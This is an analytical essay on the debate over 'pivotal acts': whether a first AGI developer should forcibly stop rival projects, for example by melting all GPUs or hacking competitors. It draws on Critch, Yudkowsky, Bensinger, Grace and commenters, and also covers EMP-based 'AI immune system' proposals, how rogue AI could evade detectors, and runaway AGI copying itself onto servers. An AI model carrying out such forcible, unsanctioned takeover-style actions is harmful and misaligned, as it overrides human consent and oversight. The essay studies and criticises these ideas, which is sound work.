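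The comparison fits one nuclear plant better than a world with many AGI projects. Layers of defence at a careful company do nothing about a careless one, which is the problem a pivotal act is supposed to solve. Nuclear plants have such layers partly because governments require them. So the analogy makes a decent case for regulating AI, but someone could accept everything Kulveit says about reactors and still doubt that governments will act in time.

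Kulveit also objected to sorting things into binary categories. Yudkowsky and others divide AI systems into strong ones, which can perform pivotal acts, and weak ones, which can't. They then sort other things to match, so that a tool for seeing what happens inside an AI counts as useful for weak systems and useless for strong ones. Repeating this turns most differences of degree into differences of kind. Kulveit supported someone trying this approach, although he expected it to fail, so long as many other people tried something else.

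This is a fair description of the argument against "pivotal weak acts", because that argument depends on a fairly sharp line between weak and strong systems.

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, defended the concept, arguing that Kulveit's rule about complex systems was far too general to trust with something as new as AGI. "You just die if you over-rely on the heuristic," he wrote. He argued that classifying AGI as a "complex event" ignores nearly everything known about it, including computer science and how engineers build these systems. Bensinger also denied that the tidy problem was harder. He thought its difficulty was only easier to see and feel, because somebody had finally described a concrete sequence of events. In his view, people who stay vague can remain hopeful because they never have to face the tradeoffs.

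Kulveit protested that Bensinger was answering a cruder claim, that heroism never makes a big difference. But Bensinger was right that a rule of thumb can't settle the matter, and the three-billion-year challenge is weak evidence, since nobody existed to choose an act for almost all of that time. The novelty of AGI doesn't support his side either, because it gives us reason to distrust analogies with reactors but doesn't show that survival takes a single decisive step. Bensinger based that belief on his separate conviction that humanity will die unless it uses some new technology to stop AGI from spreading.

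Raemon, who wrote the post, took a position between them, arguing that many vague plans sound helpful but would not get humanity out of the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them, though several plans might work together without any one being decisive. Kulveit agreed that it was worth asking what safe end a plan implies, but he thinks gradual pressures could lead there without any event that people would recognise as important at the time. Critics who prefer politics have to answer that question too, because a campaign for regulation can be as vague about how the danger ends as a lab that promises its AGI will do "something".

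### Why a godlike machine could seem the modest option

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, offers an explanation for why clever people who were frightened of AGI would find an engineering plan more realistic than a political one, which neither dr_s nor Kulveit does. She bases it on the conversations around her, which she parodies in a short dialogue. Some people propose to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, admitting that this is ambitious but pointing out that they are extremely smart. They give up after about fifteen years. When someone asks whether they might try to stop the dangerous AI from being built, they reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they aren't delusional.

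She objects to a double standard. In technical alignment, she writes, people respond to enormous challenges with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, but they treat a comparable difficulty in slowing AI down as a reason to end the discussion. She finds it far from obvious that slowing AI down is much harder than designing an acceptably safe machine that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone else designs a dangerous one.

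The joke about perfect goodness fits a sovereign AI better than a pivotal act. MIRI's "minimal aligned AGI" was a retreat from the ambition to build a sovereign. The more careful version of her complaint does apply to pivotal acts, because there she compares the difficulty of two plans without assuming that either is easy.

Grace suspects that people reasoning about AI risk are biased toward treating any nonzero force as unlimited. They call a regulation worthless if it won't block every dangerous project, and they count a delay as no delay if it can't last forever. She adds that this diagnosis may be unfair. Yudkowsky has a reason to think this way about regulation, because he believes one careless project is enough to kill everyone. He has less reason to do so about delay, because he also expects people could solve alignment given enough time.

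To show that restraint is ordinary, she lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers working on recombinant DNA organised their own moratorium. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement. Economic incentives can also be weaker than people assume. Fleming noticed what mould did to bacteria in 1928, and nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

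One of her cases also shows the limits of the evidence. A scientist in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies and went to prison for it. The punishment probably discouraged others, so the case counts as a success for restraint, but the babies had already been born. Restraint that allows an occasional violation is enough for gene editing, but not for AGI if Yudkowsky is right that the first violation kills everyone.

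Grace has another argument that avoids this problem. If an unaligned superintelligence would destroy the world as soon as its makers asked it for something, it has no value to them, and no deep economic force pulls anyone to build it. She observes that the whole world avoids eating sand because hardly anyone wants to and people know it. On this view, the political task is to get a fact widely understood, which is easier than maintaining an agreement that every member would gain by breaking. Developers may be wrong about the fact, as Grace acknowledges, or may care more about scientific glory than about a distant risk. People make this mistake about the fact in Yudkowsky's picture of AGI as a machine that produces streams of gold right up to the disaster.

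She has no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI research, but she thinks "probably" is a better first guess than "of course not". She also says she is describing her own part of a large community, so her dialogue is better evidence that the attitude existed than of how common it was.

### The academic versions

Academic critics in 2025 and 2026 made a similar charge against alignment research in general, so not all of it clearly applies to pivotal acts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) warns against treating alignment as a complete technical solution. Its example is a 2026 statement from MIRI that the only reasonable response to the risk of extinction is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. Großmann reads this as a belief that people can solve alignment once and for all and then safely resume. It's an odd example of technology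 replacing politics, because a halt to AI development is a political demand. The remaining part of the charge is about MIRI's condition for ending the halt, which is that someone has solved alignment.

Großmann's first claim is that alignment has no well-defined target, because people's values vary, conflict and change over time, and AI systems may change them too. This is a serious problem for a sovereign AI, but it matters much less for an AI that only has to build a brain scanner. One purpose of limiting the AI to a task was to avoid this problem.

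His second claim is that nobody can generally guarantee alignment even when the target is clear. He cites proofs that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. For sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always decide while the system is running whether an action will cause harm. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and that people can achieve narrow objectives under restricted conditions. The GPU example has a narrow objective, but it would take place in the open air across the entire planet. A scanner in a closed laboratory comes closer to the restricted conditions he describes.

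His third claim is the strongest objection to pivotal acts. It holds that a successfully aligned system can still cause harm through the way people and institutions respond to it. Military hardware also contains GPUs, as dr_s pointed out, and a country that suddenly lost those GPUs might treat the loss as an attack, even though the AI had done exactly what its operators intended. This is the ripple effect that Selbst and colleagues described, on a far larger scale.

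*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that treating alignment as engineering alone ignores the structures that determine who specifies an AI's objectives and who bears the risks of failure. Pivotal acts are an extreme case, because a small group would choose the act while everyone alive would bear the risk. Yudkowsky would accept a very high risk of mass death because he thought the alternative was worse for everybody, but the people exposed to that risk might want to judge that for themselves.

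Two other papers pose weaker challenges to the idea. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviews research on value alignment and warns that the field's technical focus may crowd out the question of which values to choose. It cites a caution that developers may expect capable enough technology to answer that question. MIRI's plan postpones the choice of values until the stable period after the act, so the warning applies more to that period than to the act itself. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that society must align its economy with human wellbeing before it can align AI, since an AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth. That may be true, but reforming the economy takes longer than regulating AI labs, so the argument is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks there is no time even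 to regulate the labs.

### The two examples under Sarewitz and Nelson's rules

Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules for technological fixes make the charge more definite. This table extends the rules to AGI, and its verdicts are not Sarewitz and Nelson's own.

| Rule | Melting all GPUs | Uploading fifty researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The technology embodies the link between problem and solution | Partly: it removes the hardware that rivals need, for as long as nobody replaces it | No: it produces researchers, who must then find a solution and get others to use it |
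| People can judge the effects by uncontroversial criteria | The destruction, yes; whether it prevented a catastrophe, no | The speed of the research, yes; whether its conclusions are right, perhaps not |
| Research improves a standardised core that already exists | No | No |

The destructive example, melting GPUs, fits the first rule better than the peaceful one, uploading. But Otto raised the possibility that an AI would have to keep melting GPUs indefinitely, along with any future hardware that could run AI, which would turn a single act into permanent enforcement. The uploading plan is more like teaching children to read. According to ASU News, Sarewitz and Nelson think progress is much harder when people have to apply knowledge through training, incentives, organisations or policies than when an effective technology already contains most of it.

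The second rule matters for politics because clear benefits let doctors, schools, insurers and regulators coordinate around a vaccine without agreeing on much else. The benefit of melting the GPUs would be much harder to see. A commenter in Otto's thread argued that if you could prove you had secretly melted every GPU with nanotechnology designed by an AI, people should see that the same AI without safeguards could have killed them. That would be good evidence that such an AI is dangerous, but it would not show that anyone else was about to build one, and people who had just lost their computers would probably ask about that.

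Both examples fail the third rule, partly because the inventions are missing but more fundamentally because Yudkowsky's argument leaves no room for trial and error. The first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and two centuries of improvement answered many objections about its safety and effectiveness. Yudkowsky argues, by contrast, that the first attempt with a powerful enough system has to succeed.

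None of this shows that a treaty is more likely to succeed. Treaties also depend on incentives and organisations, and people argue about whether they work, so by these standards a treaty is more like the teaching of reading than a vaccine. The rules help predict when research will solve a social problem quickly, but they can't be used to show that diplomats would solve it sooner.

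## Critch's case against AI developers who intend a pivotal act

Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and he thinks somebody may one day need to destroy dangerous AI hardware in an emergency. But he doesn't want AI companies to plan on being the ones who do it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2022, he argues that people justify the plan with a bad argument, and that holding the intention does harm even if nobody acts on it.

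Critch was writing for effective altruists and the rationalist community around LessWrong, and he had heard the argument from dozens of people in these circles. Some said jokingly that a lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, and took it back when he pressed them. But at least a dozen told him that AGI labs should obviously shut down other AGI labs by force. He doesn't think they were a majority, and he says many others had measured views on regulation. His count comes from his own conversations, so it doesn't establish how common the view was, but it does show that some people held it.

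He also wanted less of the joking, because as AI gets more powerful, the jokes might greatly frighten outsiders who can't tell them from plans. Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" has a similar problem, since someone who hears the phrase secondhand can't tell that he didn't mean it as a plan.

The post covers acts that "forcibly" shut down all other AGI projects. Critch counts a method as forcible if it violates private property or the norms of public communication, or threatens to. He gives four examples:

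- hacking into competitors' computers and destroying their data
- sending out tiny robots that find and destroy AI hardware without directly harming anyone
- flooding the media with machine-written campaigns to get competitors closed down by legal means
- demonstrating a powerful weapon of one of these kinds and telling competitors to shut down "or else"

An act can therefore be forcible without being violent or even illegal. Uploading fifty researchers is not on the list and is not covered by the definition, so Critch's critique applies to pivotal acts in the narrow sense but not to much of Arbital's category.

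The last example resembles Critch's own recommendation that a company show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders so that they will regulate AI. The main difference is that a regulator who has seen a demonstration is free to do nothing, or to restrict the company that gave it, whereas a competitor facing a threat has to give in or suffer. Still, the company chooses what to demonstrate, and officials who have just watched an AI break into a secure network may find it hard to treat this purely as information.

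### The three-step argument

Critch sets out the argument he kept hearing roughly as follows:

1. AGI could cause human extinction if its developers don't align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware.

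He accepts the first step, and the second too, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". The change matters because whoever allows the other projects to continue seems the natural one to stop them. In his version that is the world rather than the group, and the first developer is only one of many who might help.

With or without the edit, the third step doesn't follow from the other two. They establish that someone has to prevent unsafe AGI, but not that it has to be the first developer, or that the developer has to use force or its AGI to do it. Critch's alternative starts before AGI exists. A company on the way to AGI will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people, and it can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who hadn't believed such things were possible or worrying. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch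 doesn't want to leave the job entirely to governments, and expects the tech sector to contribute advice and infrastructure. He objects to one company doing all the work and making all the judgement calls.

A commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts "aren't engaging in a fallacy, they're just much more pessimistic" about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions to act. The commenter thought this was the main source of disagreement. People who expect the United Nations or humanity at large to be persuadable generally don't support unilateral pivotal acts, for the reasons Critch gives.

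The commenter is right about the best version of the argument. Critch's three steps leave out Yudkowsky's premise that persuasion and regulation won't stop every group in time. If that premise is true and no weaker technology would do the job, the conclusion follows. Even the people Critch describes held some version of this premise. In his account, they said that labs should use force "because otherwise it won't get done", which is a brief political forecast.

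So "fallacy" is the wrong word for most of them, but Critch is right to complain, because a prediction about what every relevant government will do over many years deserves more than half a sentence. People who repeat the argument without stating that prediction can also forget that they are relying on one, and predictions can change, as Yudkowsky's did when Shulman brought up the chip supply chain.

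Critch did little to defend the opposite forecast. He wrote that there were many viable options for regulating AI but described hardly any of them, and one reader who hoped he was right asked him to write a post explaining them. His sequel that June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is about ways for many people and institutions to share the work. The same reader thought most proponents would readily admit that a pivotal act will probably fail, and that they rate regulation's chances even lower. The reader suspected this was partly because some founders of the AI safety field had a libertarian background, and suggested that governments might be less slow and incompetent than those founders assumed. The comment gives no evidence about anyone's motives, and a libertarian background wouldn't make the founders wrong about regulation.

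Critch's alternative requires enough time between the first alarming AI and the first lethal AI for outsiders to see the alarming one and respond. Critch expects such a gap, but Yudkowsky's faster timetable would leave little time for demonstrations. Outsiders would also have to draw the right lesson. A defence official who sees an AI do something nobody thought possible may conclude that it is dangerous, or may want the military to have one as soon as possible.

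### Could the first safe AGI simply defend people?

Another reader thought Critch conceded too much by accepting the second step. The reader suggested that if the first AGI were safe, the leading project could protect people by making them harder to harm, even if other projects continued.

The reader suggested several ways to do this. The safe AI could defend people directly, for example by getting vaccines out quickly when someone releases a virus. It could deter attacks by promising to shut down any AI that tried to harm large numbers of people, which the reader considered a much smaller breach of norms than shutting AIs down in advance. It could also help people make deals and reduce conflict. The leading project might use its research and market advantages to grow peacefully and faster than its rivals. The reader argued that anyone who believes all this would fail has to assume both that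 attack is far easier than defence and that deterrence and cooperation wouldn't calm things down when several sides can attack.

The discussion then turned to extortion, after a comment that its writer later withdrew. The reader didn't see why threats would give misaligned AIs a large advantage over aligned ones. An aligned AI could commit to severe retaliation, which would make blackmail less attractive, and a sufficiently capable agent might not give in to blackmail at all. If somebody has managed to build a safe AI, people may also have good tools for seeing what other AIs are doing. The reader added that an aligned AI's values might permit it to use extortion itself.

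The reader then noticed a problem with this argument. Caution takes time and money, so less cautious projects might overtake the first AGI even if it is safe. How fast the leading project grows would depend on how much its head start helps, how much its caution slows it, and whether other people want the cautious project to win and help it. The reader wasn't sure what the outcome would be.

Defence and deterrence seem promising against traceable attacks that take weeks. They do much less against the sudden, secret attack in Yudkowsky's standard scenario, because a vaccine would arrive too late and retaliation would save nobody. So whether the second step holds depends largely on what kinds of attack an AGI could carry out, which is mostly a technical question.

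Deterrence also brings back some of Critch's worries. To promise credibly that it will shut down any AI that attacks people, a company needs to be able to find and disable hardware almost anywhere, which is much the same ability it would need for a forcible pivotal act. Its competitors have to take its word that it will wait for an attack before using that ability.

### Harm from the intention alone

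In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch expects a company that intends to shut down everyone else to run into trouble first with hiring, because it needs employees who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a highly adversarial attitude to the rest of the world.

Critch argues that employees of a company planning a pivotal act will distrust neighbouring institutions and find it hard to work with them in good faith, so those institutions will stop wanting to help. Distrust will then spread inside the company. As the team grows and people come and go, its members will know each other less well and the sense of "us against the world" will fade. Colleagues may see a new hire who disagrees with the company's outlook as an outsider, and may begin to suspect that some people on the team won't go through with the plan. If the company does eventually get hold of a powerful technology, its people will feel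 pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can defend themselves or shut the company down. Managers will find it hard to stop them from doing something rash that increases the risk of extinction.

Critch also expects harm outside the company, through racing and fear. If one developer means to shut down the rest, the first to succeed takes everything, including some control over the future and the chance to apply its own theory of how to make AI safe. The others become more desperate and take more risks. When employees change jobs, competitors learn from them that the company is willing to violate their property. Competitors may also fear for their physical safety, because an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. Critch thinks this fear also leads to more desperation and less safety.

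Critch presents all this as prediction and gives no example of an organisation where it happened. The part about management seems plausible, but it would also apply to many other organisations with a controversial mission and a need for discretion, and some of those manage to function.

A supporter of pivotal acts could accept every item on the list and still want to go ahead. If humanity will almost certainly die out otherwise, a badly run and widely disliked company is a much smaller harm. Critch doesn't estimate how much the harms would raise the risk of extinction or compare that with how much a successful act would lower it, so he has no direct answer to someone who thinks the benefit is far larger.

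But this reply doesn't answer the concern about racing. A pivotal act requires the first AGI to be aligned, and developers in a hurry are less likely to align it. If the intention speeds up the race, it makes the plan less likely to work. Rash decisions inside the company also make the plan less likely to work. A team that has spent years waiting for a chance to act seems especially prone to the unilateralist's curse, since it is likely to overestimate the benefits of acting.

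According to Critch, this harm had not yet reached the companies where it would matter most. He says OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to hold the pivotal act philosophy, and he was relieved that none of the successful research groups he talked to found the three-step argument convincing. This is only partly reassuring, since a company that intended to destroy its competitors' hardware would have good reason not to tell him.

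The commenter who denied that proponents were committing a fallacy agreed with Critch about the downsides of advocating aggressive unilateral action. The commenter thought that people who urge such action on labs they have little influence over may get "the worst of both worlds", since the talk does harm and probably changes nothing. The same objection could be raised against Rob Bensinger's recommendation that the leading AI groups aim for a pivotal act. Even if the groups ignore it, outsiders may still hear about it and wonder which company took the advice.

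### Who should be able to destroy AI hardware

Critch doesn't think everyone should give up on ways to disable AI by force. He distinguishes two proposals, which he calls Idea A (for "alright") and Idea B (for "bad").

Idea A is that humanity should develop the ability to destroy hardware in an emergency. Critch's example is a non-nuclear device that people could deploy quickly and widely to emit an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that disables electronics. The emergencies he has in mind are an AGI that has leaked onto the internet and an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. Idea B is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build this ability.

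Critch agrees with Idea A because, if people ever have to stop a runaway AI, targeting the hardware would do far less damage to everything else than explosives or brainwashing campaigns. He suspects this is the main reason well-intentioned people arrive at both ideas.

Critch rejects Idea B partly because it would cause racing and fear, and partly because invading other people's property to destroy their hardware is risky and frightening whoever does it. Having an AGI carry out the act, or even just recommend it, adds the danger that the AGI is deceptive or misaligned in some way that nobody understands. Critch and Yudkowsky hold similar views on this point.

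This makes Critch's version of the solutionism charge narrower than dr_s's objection to a minority imposing its rule with a weapon. Critch wants humanity to have a weapon, and he would accept a highly technical answer to a runaway AI. He objects to technologists assuming that they have to do everything themselves. In his view, a pivotal act could use the right technology but be carried out by the wrong people, a problem that better engineering wouldn't fix.

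However, Idea A doesn't have everyone's consent either. A nation developing AGI against the wishes of others would not approve of a strike on its data centres, and would very likely regard one as an act of war. Other governments might also worry about a weapon that can disable their computers, and hurry to build their own. Critch describes racing and fear among companies, but governments can race and be afraid too. Idea A's advantage over Idea B is that more people would take part in the decision.

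One reader objected to the word "legitimate", which Critch had originally used to mark this difference when he wrote about supporting "legitimate" global regulatory efforts. The reader agreed that it was really important that a private lab trying to stop everyone else from building AI would make people angry, but felt that "legitimate" combined several separate complaints. If someone developed a COVID test in 2020, for example, people might object that it didn't work, that it had bad side effects, that American regulators hadn't approved it, or that the developer's boss wouldn't allow it. Calling the test "not legitimate" suggests that each of these complaints implies the others. The reader also thought the word suggested a class of global managers who use it against whatever they dislike.

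Critch called this his favourite feedback so far and changed the text, which now refers to regulatory efforts from "a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording is better because people can check who has agreed to something, but it leaves open how broad the base has to be. The United States and China together might be able to enforce a ban on everyone else, and a small country with one data centre might see little difference between that and a pivotal act.

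The commenter who had blamed pessimism for the disagreement also made a more practical objection, that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who talk about pivotal acts, the commenter argued, imagine a world much like the present one, in which they are worried about extinction from AGI and most organisations aren't. Saying that this is the UN's job doesn't help them if they can't get the UN to care.

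This is a fair criticism of Idea A as it stands. Critch says who shouldn't build the emergency devices, but not who should, who would pay for them, or who would decide that an emergency had begun. The last question would be especially hard if an AGI had copied itself onto thousands of ordinary servers, because someone would have to choose which computers to sacrifice. But the commenter's objection doesn't make Idea B a good plan. Critch could answer that a company that makes itself feared makes it harder for anyone to get the UN to care, and that his suggestion of showing evidence to outsiders is at least a first step.

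Another gap in Idea A is that it depends on the kind of cooperation between governments that Yudkowsky doesn't expect. Unlike his pivotal act, it doesn't obviously need an AGI, since engineers could develop EMP devices without one, so it avoids the problem of aligning an AGI. But governments would have to agree to build the devices and be willing to use them. Governments that could agree on that could probably also agree to inspect data centres, and would then need the weapon only against those who refused.

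### Trading technical ability for political ability

One commenter suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other. Someone who could build an aligned "Jupiter Brain" (a planet-sized computer) in a basement would need no political ability, and a head of state who cured ageing and took over the world would need no technical ability. The commenter found both cases implausible and thought that a realistic strategy needs some of both abilities.

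Critch liked this, and said that people had been presenting a tradeoff as an either-or choice. He had considered writing a follow-up about the best available combinations of two goals, doing as much good as possible unilaterally and respecting boundaries and norms of consent among many parties. He thought that technical ability contributes more to the first and political ability more to the second.

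The tradeoff matters for safety because, as the commenter also argued, weaker and less general AIs are easier to align and test. A potentially dangerous AI should be as weak as it can be while still doing its job, just as a phone app should have as few permissions as practical. This is close to Yudkowsky's Principle of Minimality, but the commenter's tradeoff also suggests that consent has a technical benefit as well as a moral one. It makes the job easier, so the AI needs less dangerous ability. An AI that has to find and destroy hidden hardware worldwide needs to be extremely capable. If the hardware's owners have agreed to inspections, a far weaker AI could help check that they comply.

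Yudkowsky would probably accept that the tradeoff exists but deny that anyone can use it, since he had already rejected Ngo's monitoring plan on political grounds. Saying that political ability could make up for missing technical ability doesn't help someone who expects to have very little of either.

The commenter was more hopeful, but expected only modest change. A shock such as COVID-19 or a startling new AI model doesn't make political actors smarter, but it may change their priorities, and people who have prepared can benefit. Someone who had already met everyone at the US Food and Drug Administration when the pandemic began, and had factories, supply chains and emergency trial designs ready, would have found it much easier to get a vaccine approved quickly. The commenter had noticed a similar change among software engineers. Many who heard about PaLM, a large language model from Google,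 or DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, now instinctively saw the technology as dangerous and started to think about safety, although they had no plan. Another reader asked what about these systems had convinced them, and whether the commenter had tried to persuade the same people before. Critch's proposal depends on the answer, because a demonstration that worries software engineers may have little effect on a minister.

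## Many actors instead of one: pivotal processes and the objections to them

Two months after *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch published a sequel about what people could do instead. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he agrees that humanity is on a dangerous path and needs a large change of direction. He objects to having a single agent make the whole change, whether a person, an institution or an AI system.

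In his terms, a pivotal outcome is a state of the world that puts humanity on a safer path. An institution that brings one about alone has carried out a pivotal act. If several states and companies each bring about part of it, they have carried out a pivotal process.

His example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system". In it, the whole internet, including satellites and connected household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. The emitters are the emergency weapons of his earlier Idea A, spread around the world and linked to some kind of detector. If one company imposed all this, it would be a pivotal act. But one group could design the emitters, another could build them, and each government could decide whether to install them on its own territory.

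Critch says the example needs many more details and improvements, but he asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would be enough. He wanted to discuss how people reach an outcome and used the immune system as a placeholder, but many of the replies were about the immune system itself.

Critch admits that getting something done through many actors is usually harder, but he expects it to be both safer and easier in this case. It would be safer because people can build the system piece by piece, without changing the whole world at once. It would be easier because nobody alarms others by planning to change the world alone, and because no company has to employ many developers who think like "villains", a term he takes from the researcher John Wentworth. The chief executive of such a company would have to wonder whether one of these developers might leave with an AGI on a thumb drive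 and use it against the company for some greater good. Critch doesn't predict that a pivotal process will succeed, and he says it would require solving a great many coordination problems.

Critch also quotes Yudkowsky's claim that there are no pivotal weak acts, and agrees with it. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody has to align a powerful AI well enough to use it, while Critch concludes that nobody should try to get so much out of one actor. Dividing the work leaves the finished system just as powerful, though, and a network that can destroy any computer on Earth is dangerous whether one company or forty governments built it. But the division does let people make mistakes on a small scale. If the first country to install emitters finds that they destroy hospital computers, the second can wait for a better design. Yudkowsky thinks the first use of a powerful AGI allows no such trial and error,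 so this is an advantage if there is enough time to use it.

### Who would run the emitters?

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether Critch was imagining superhuman AGIs that rewrote the world's software so that nobody could break in, even through hardware flaws. He also asked how the world dictatorship that would run the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. Would AI drones kill political leaders who opposed the plan, to limit civilian casualties? Who would control the drones, and would the dictatorship stay friendly to its citizens?

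He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about these things being scary. He said plans sound less frightening when people leave the details vague, and recommended George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language" on the subject. He argued that nobody could tell whether Critch had a less scary proposal "until you make a less vague one".

Critch had not proposed a dictatorship or any drones, and governments that each control the emitters on their own territory are not a world government. But if a large country stays out, a rogue AI can run there, and the other countries must either accept that risk or force the country to join. Yudkowsky was right to ask which Critch would choose, because Critch doesn't say.

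His demand for detail also counts against him, however, because he kept his own preferred pivotal act private.

As another reader interpreted the disagreement, Critch believed that some strategy leads to safety without going outside the Overton window, and Yudkowsky was answering that the immune system isn't such a strategy. The reader suggested that perhaps nobody in the discussion could currently name one. Every practical strategy might even include something most people would now refuse to consider. In that case Critch could still say that his drastic measure has more people's consent, but he couldn't present it as the ordinary option.

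Another commenter wanted the debate to start from specific outcomes, because acts and processes can probably reach different ones. If nobody else has the hardware to build AGI, it is clear why the world is safe from AGI and how a pivotal act could in principle bring that about. The commenter couldn't see how a process could do the same, and doubted that anyone could build the immune system or that it would be enough. The commenter argued that the general advantages of a process don't matter if there is no good example of one. The commenter wasn't certain that safety required a surprise act by one party, but knew of no equally concrete alternative.

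This gives the pivotal act a little too much credit. Melting all the GPUs is concrete only in that the result is easy to picture. Nobody has described how to build the machines that would do it, or how to align the AI that would design them.

### Could anyone build an AI immune system?

A commenter called anonymousaisafety, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating how hard it is to make a computer secure. Yudkowsky had mentioned Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading nearby memory. The engineer replied that it works only if the attacker knows the exact hardware and software, gets code running on the target, keeps it running without interruption for minutes or even days, and avoids crashing the machine. Security researchers had reproduced the attack dozens of times in the eight years since its discovery,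 but the engineer knew of no real attack that used it.

According to the engineer, people can already build systems that are effectively impossible to hack, such as those in satellites. These systems store the program in memory that nobody can rewrite, do not run outside code, accept very little input, and use several computers that check one another. So at least some of the security Critch wanted would not require a superhuman AGI.

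The detector is a harder problem, because it has to read huge amounts of data from untrusted systems. The engineer sketched a design in which many computers inspect internet traffic and can send only short alerts, in a fixed format, to a central supervisor that has no internet connection. Each computer also sends a regular signal, perhaps a hundred times a second, so that the supervisor can detect a crash. A person reviews every alert before anyone acts on it. Even then, an attacker who took over an inspecting computer might send a false alarm that pointed to a location of their choice. The system might also fail without being hacked, if an AI's behaviour didn't look suspicious. The engineer wasn't convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any recognisable behaviour.

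The commenter who had raised the problem replied that there were four possibilities, all of them bad:

| Kind of detector | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Imprecise and quick to act | It shuts down every computer |
| Imprecise and reluctant to act | A rogue AI can probably go unnoticed |
| Precise, with no updates | Its designers had to get a very difficult task right for good, without testing it on the newest AI |
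| Precise, with regular updates | Attackers can target the updates and the people who write them |

False alarms matter a great deal because an emitter is a weapon. The engineer thought that non-nuclear pulse devices still rely on chemical explosives, which would make Critch's network more like a set of missiles. If a system based in the United States flagged a rogue AI in China or Russia, it might then have to fire into that country. If the network monitored a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each year, it would raise 1,000 false alarms a year. Human reviewers would catch some of them, but the review would also give a real rogue AI time to shield its computers, disable some emitters, or fake the signal that an emitter has fired.

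Critch could avoid the cross-border strikes by having each government control its own emitters, and he had warned readers that the example was incomplete. But the detection problem would remain however many governments took part. Like a pivotal act, a pivotal process can rely on an invention that nobody knows how to make, so involving more people doesn't by itself protect a plan from the charge of solutionism.

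### Bensinger's reasons for keeping both options

Rob Bensinger liked the idea of pivotal processes but didn't want it to replace pivotal acts. He agreed that people should look for acts that are less destructive than melting GPUs and, more importantly, easier to align. His suggestion resembles Arbital's uploading example, but in his version the thousands of fast-running copies would also keep track of AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. That adds a way to deal with rival projects, but it would also give police powers to people the rest of the world didn't choose.

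If the search showed that a process was most likely to succeed, Bensinger wrote, people should obviously go with a process. He gave four reasons not to decide that in advance:

1. He guessed that something local and act-like would be necessary, even if it was less extreme than melting GPUs.
2. The problem is already so hard and so constrained that he didn't want to rule out more options.
3. Thinking in terms of processes might encourage plans like Rube Goldberg machines, in which many steps and participants obscure the part that actually saves the world and make flaws harder to spot.
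4. The extra steps and participants might lead to design by committee, with delays that ruin otherwise promising projects.

His first reason won't persuade Critch, because it is the point they disagree about. The third applies well to Critch's immune system example, which depends on distinguishing a rogue AI from an ordinary program, a step Critch covers in half a sentence. But a plan for a pivotal act can also hide its difficult steps by leaving them for the AI to work out.

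Bensinger also thought Critch's word "safer" could mean either less likely to *cause* a bad outcome or less likely to be *followed* by one. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which banned COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the risk that a test would hurt somebody, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a company that gives up on pivotal acts may be less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, while people remain just as likely to die in one that somebody else causes. He was mildly sceptical that refusing pivotal acts makes people safer even from the companies that refuse, and much more sceptical that it makes them safer overall.

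He strongly favored sane, non-adversarial ways to slow down the whole AI field in the present. But once a particular group was building, aligning and deploying its own AGI, he wanted to avoid any step that alignment didn't require. He expected that once some group worked out how to build AGI, it would destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process was completed first. He also expected careful groups to be much slower than careless ones, so a delay would make a careful group either fail to finish in time or cut corners on safety.

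This objection applies to a process only if the process slows a careful group at that late stage. Governments that secured their networks and installed emitters years earlier wouldn't delay any AGI project, and might give the careful group more time.

Bensinger's last complaint, aimed more at *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* than at the sequel, was about stigma. He argued that even someone who gives only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act shouldn't make pivotal acts harder to talk about, because that would leave people unprepared if they needed one. He guessed that most people who thought a pivotal act was necessary were already unwilling to discuss it. He wanted the best thinkers to debate it openly, assign probabilities and compare fallback plans, and he thought humanity was in danger largely because everyone was too busy fitting their views into the Overton window.

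At those odds, stigma would be worthwhile only if its benefit when no act was needed exceeded a ninth of its harm when one was. Bensinger describes the harm but says little about the benefit. Another commenter described some of it. If many people in AI safety advocate a pivotal act, the commenter wrote, others become less likely to trust and cooperate with them, and people in the field need a cooperative relationship with decision-makers to have any influence over AGI.

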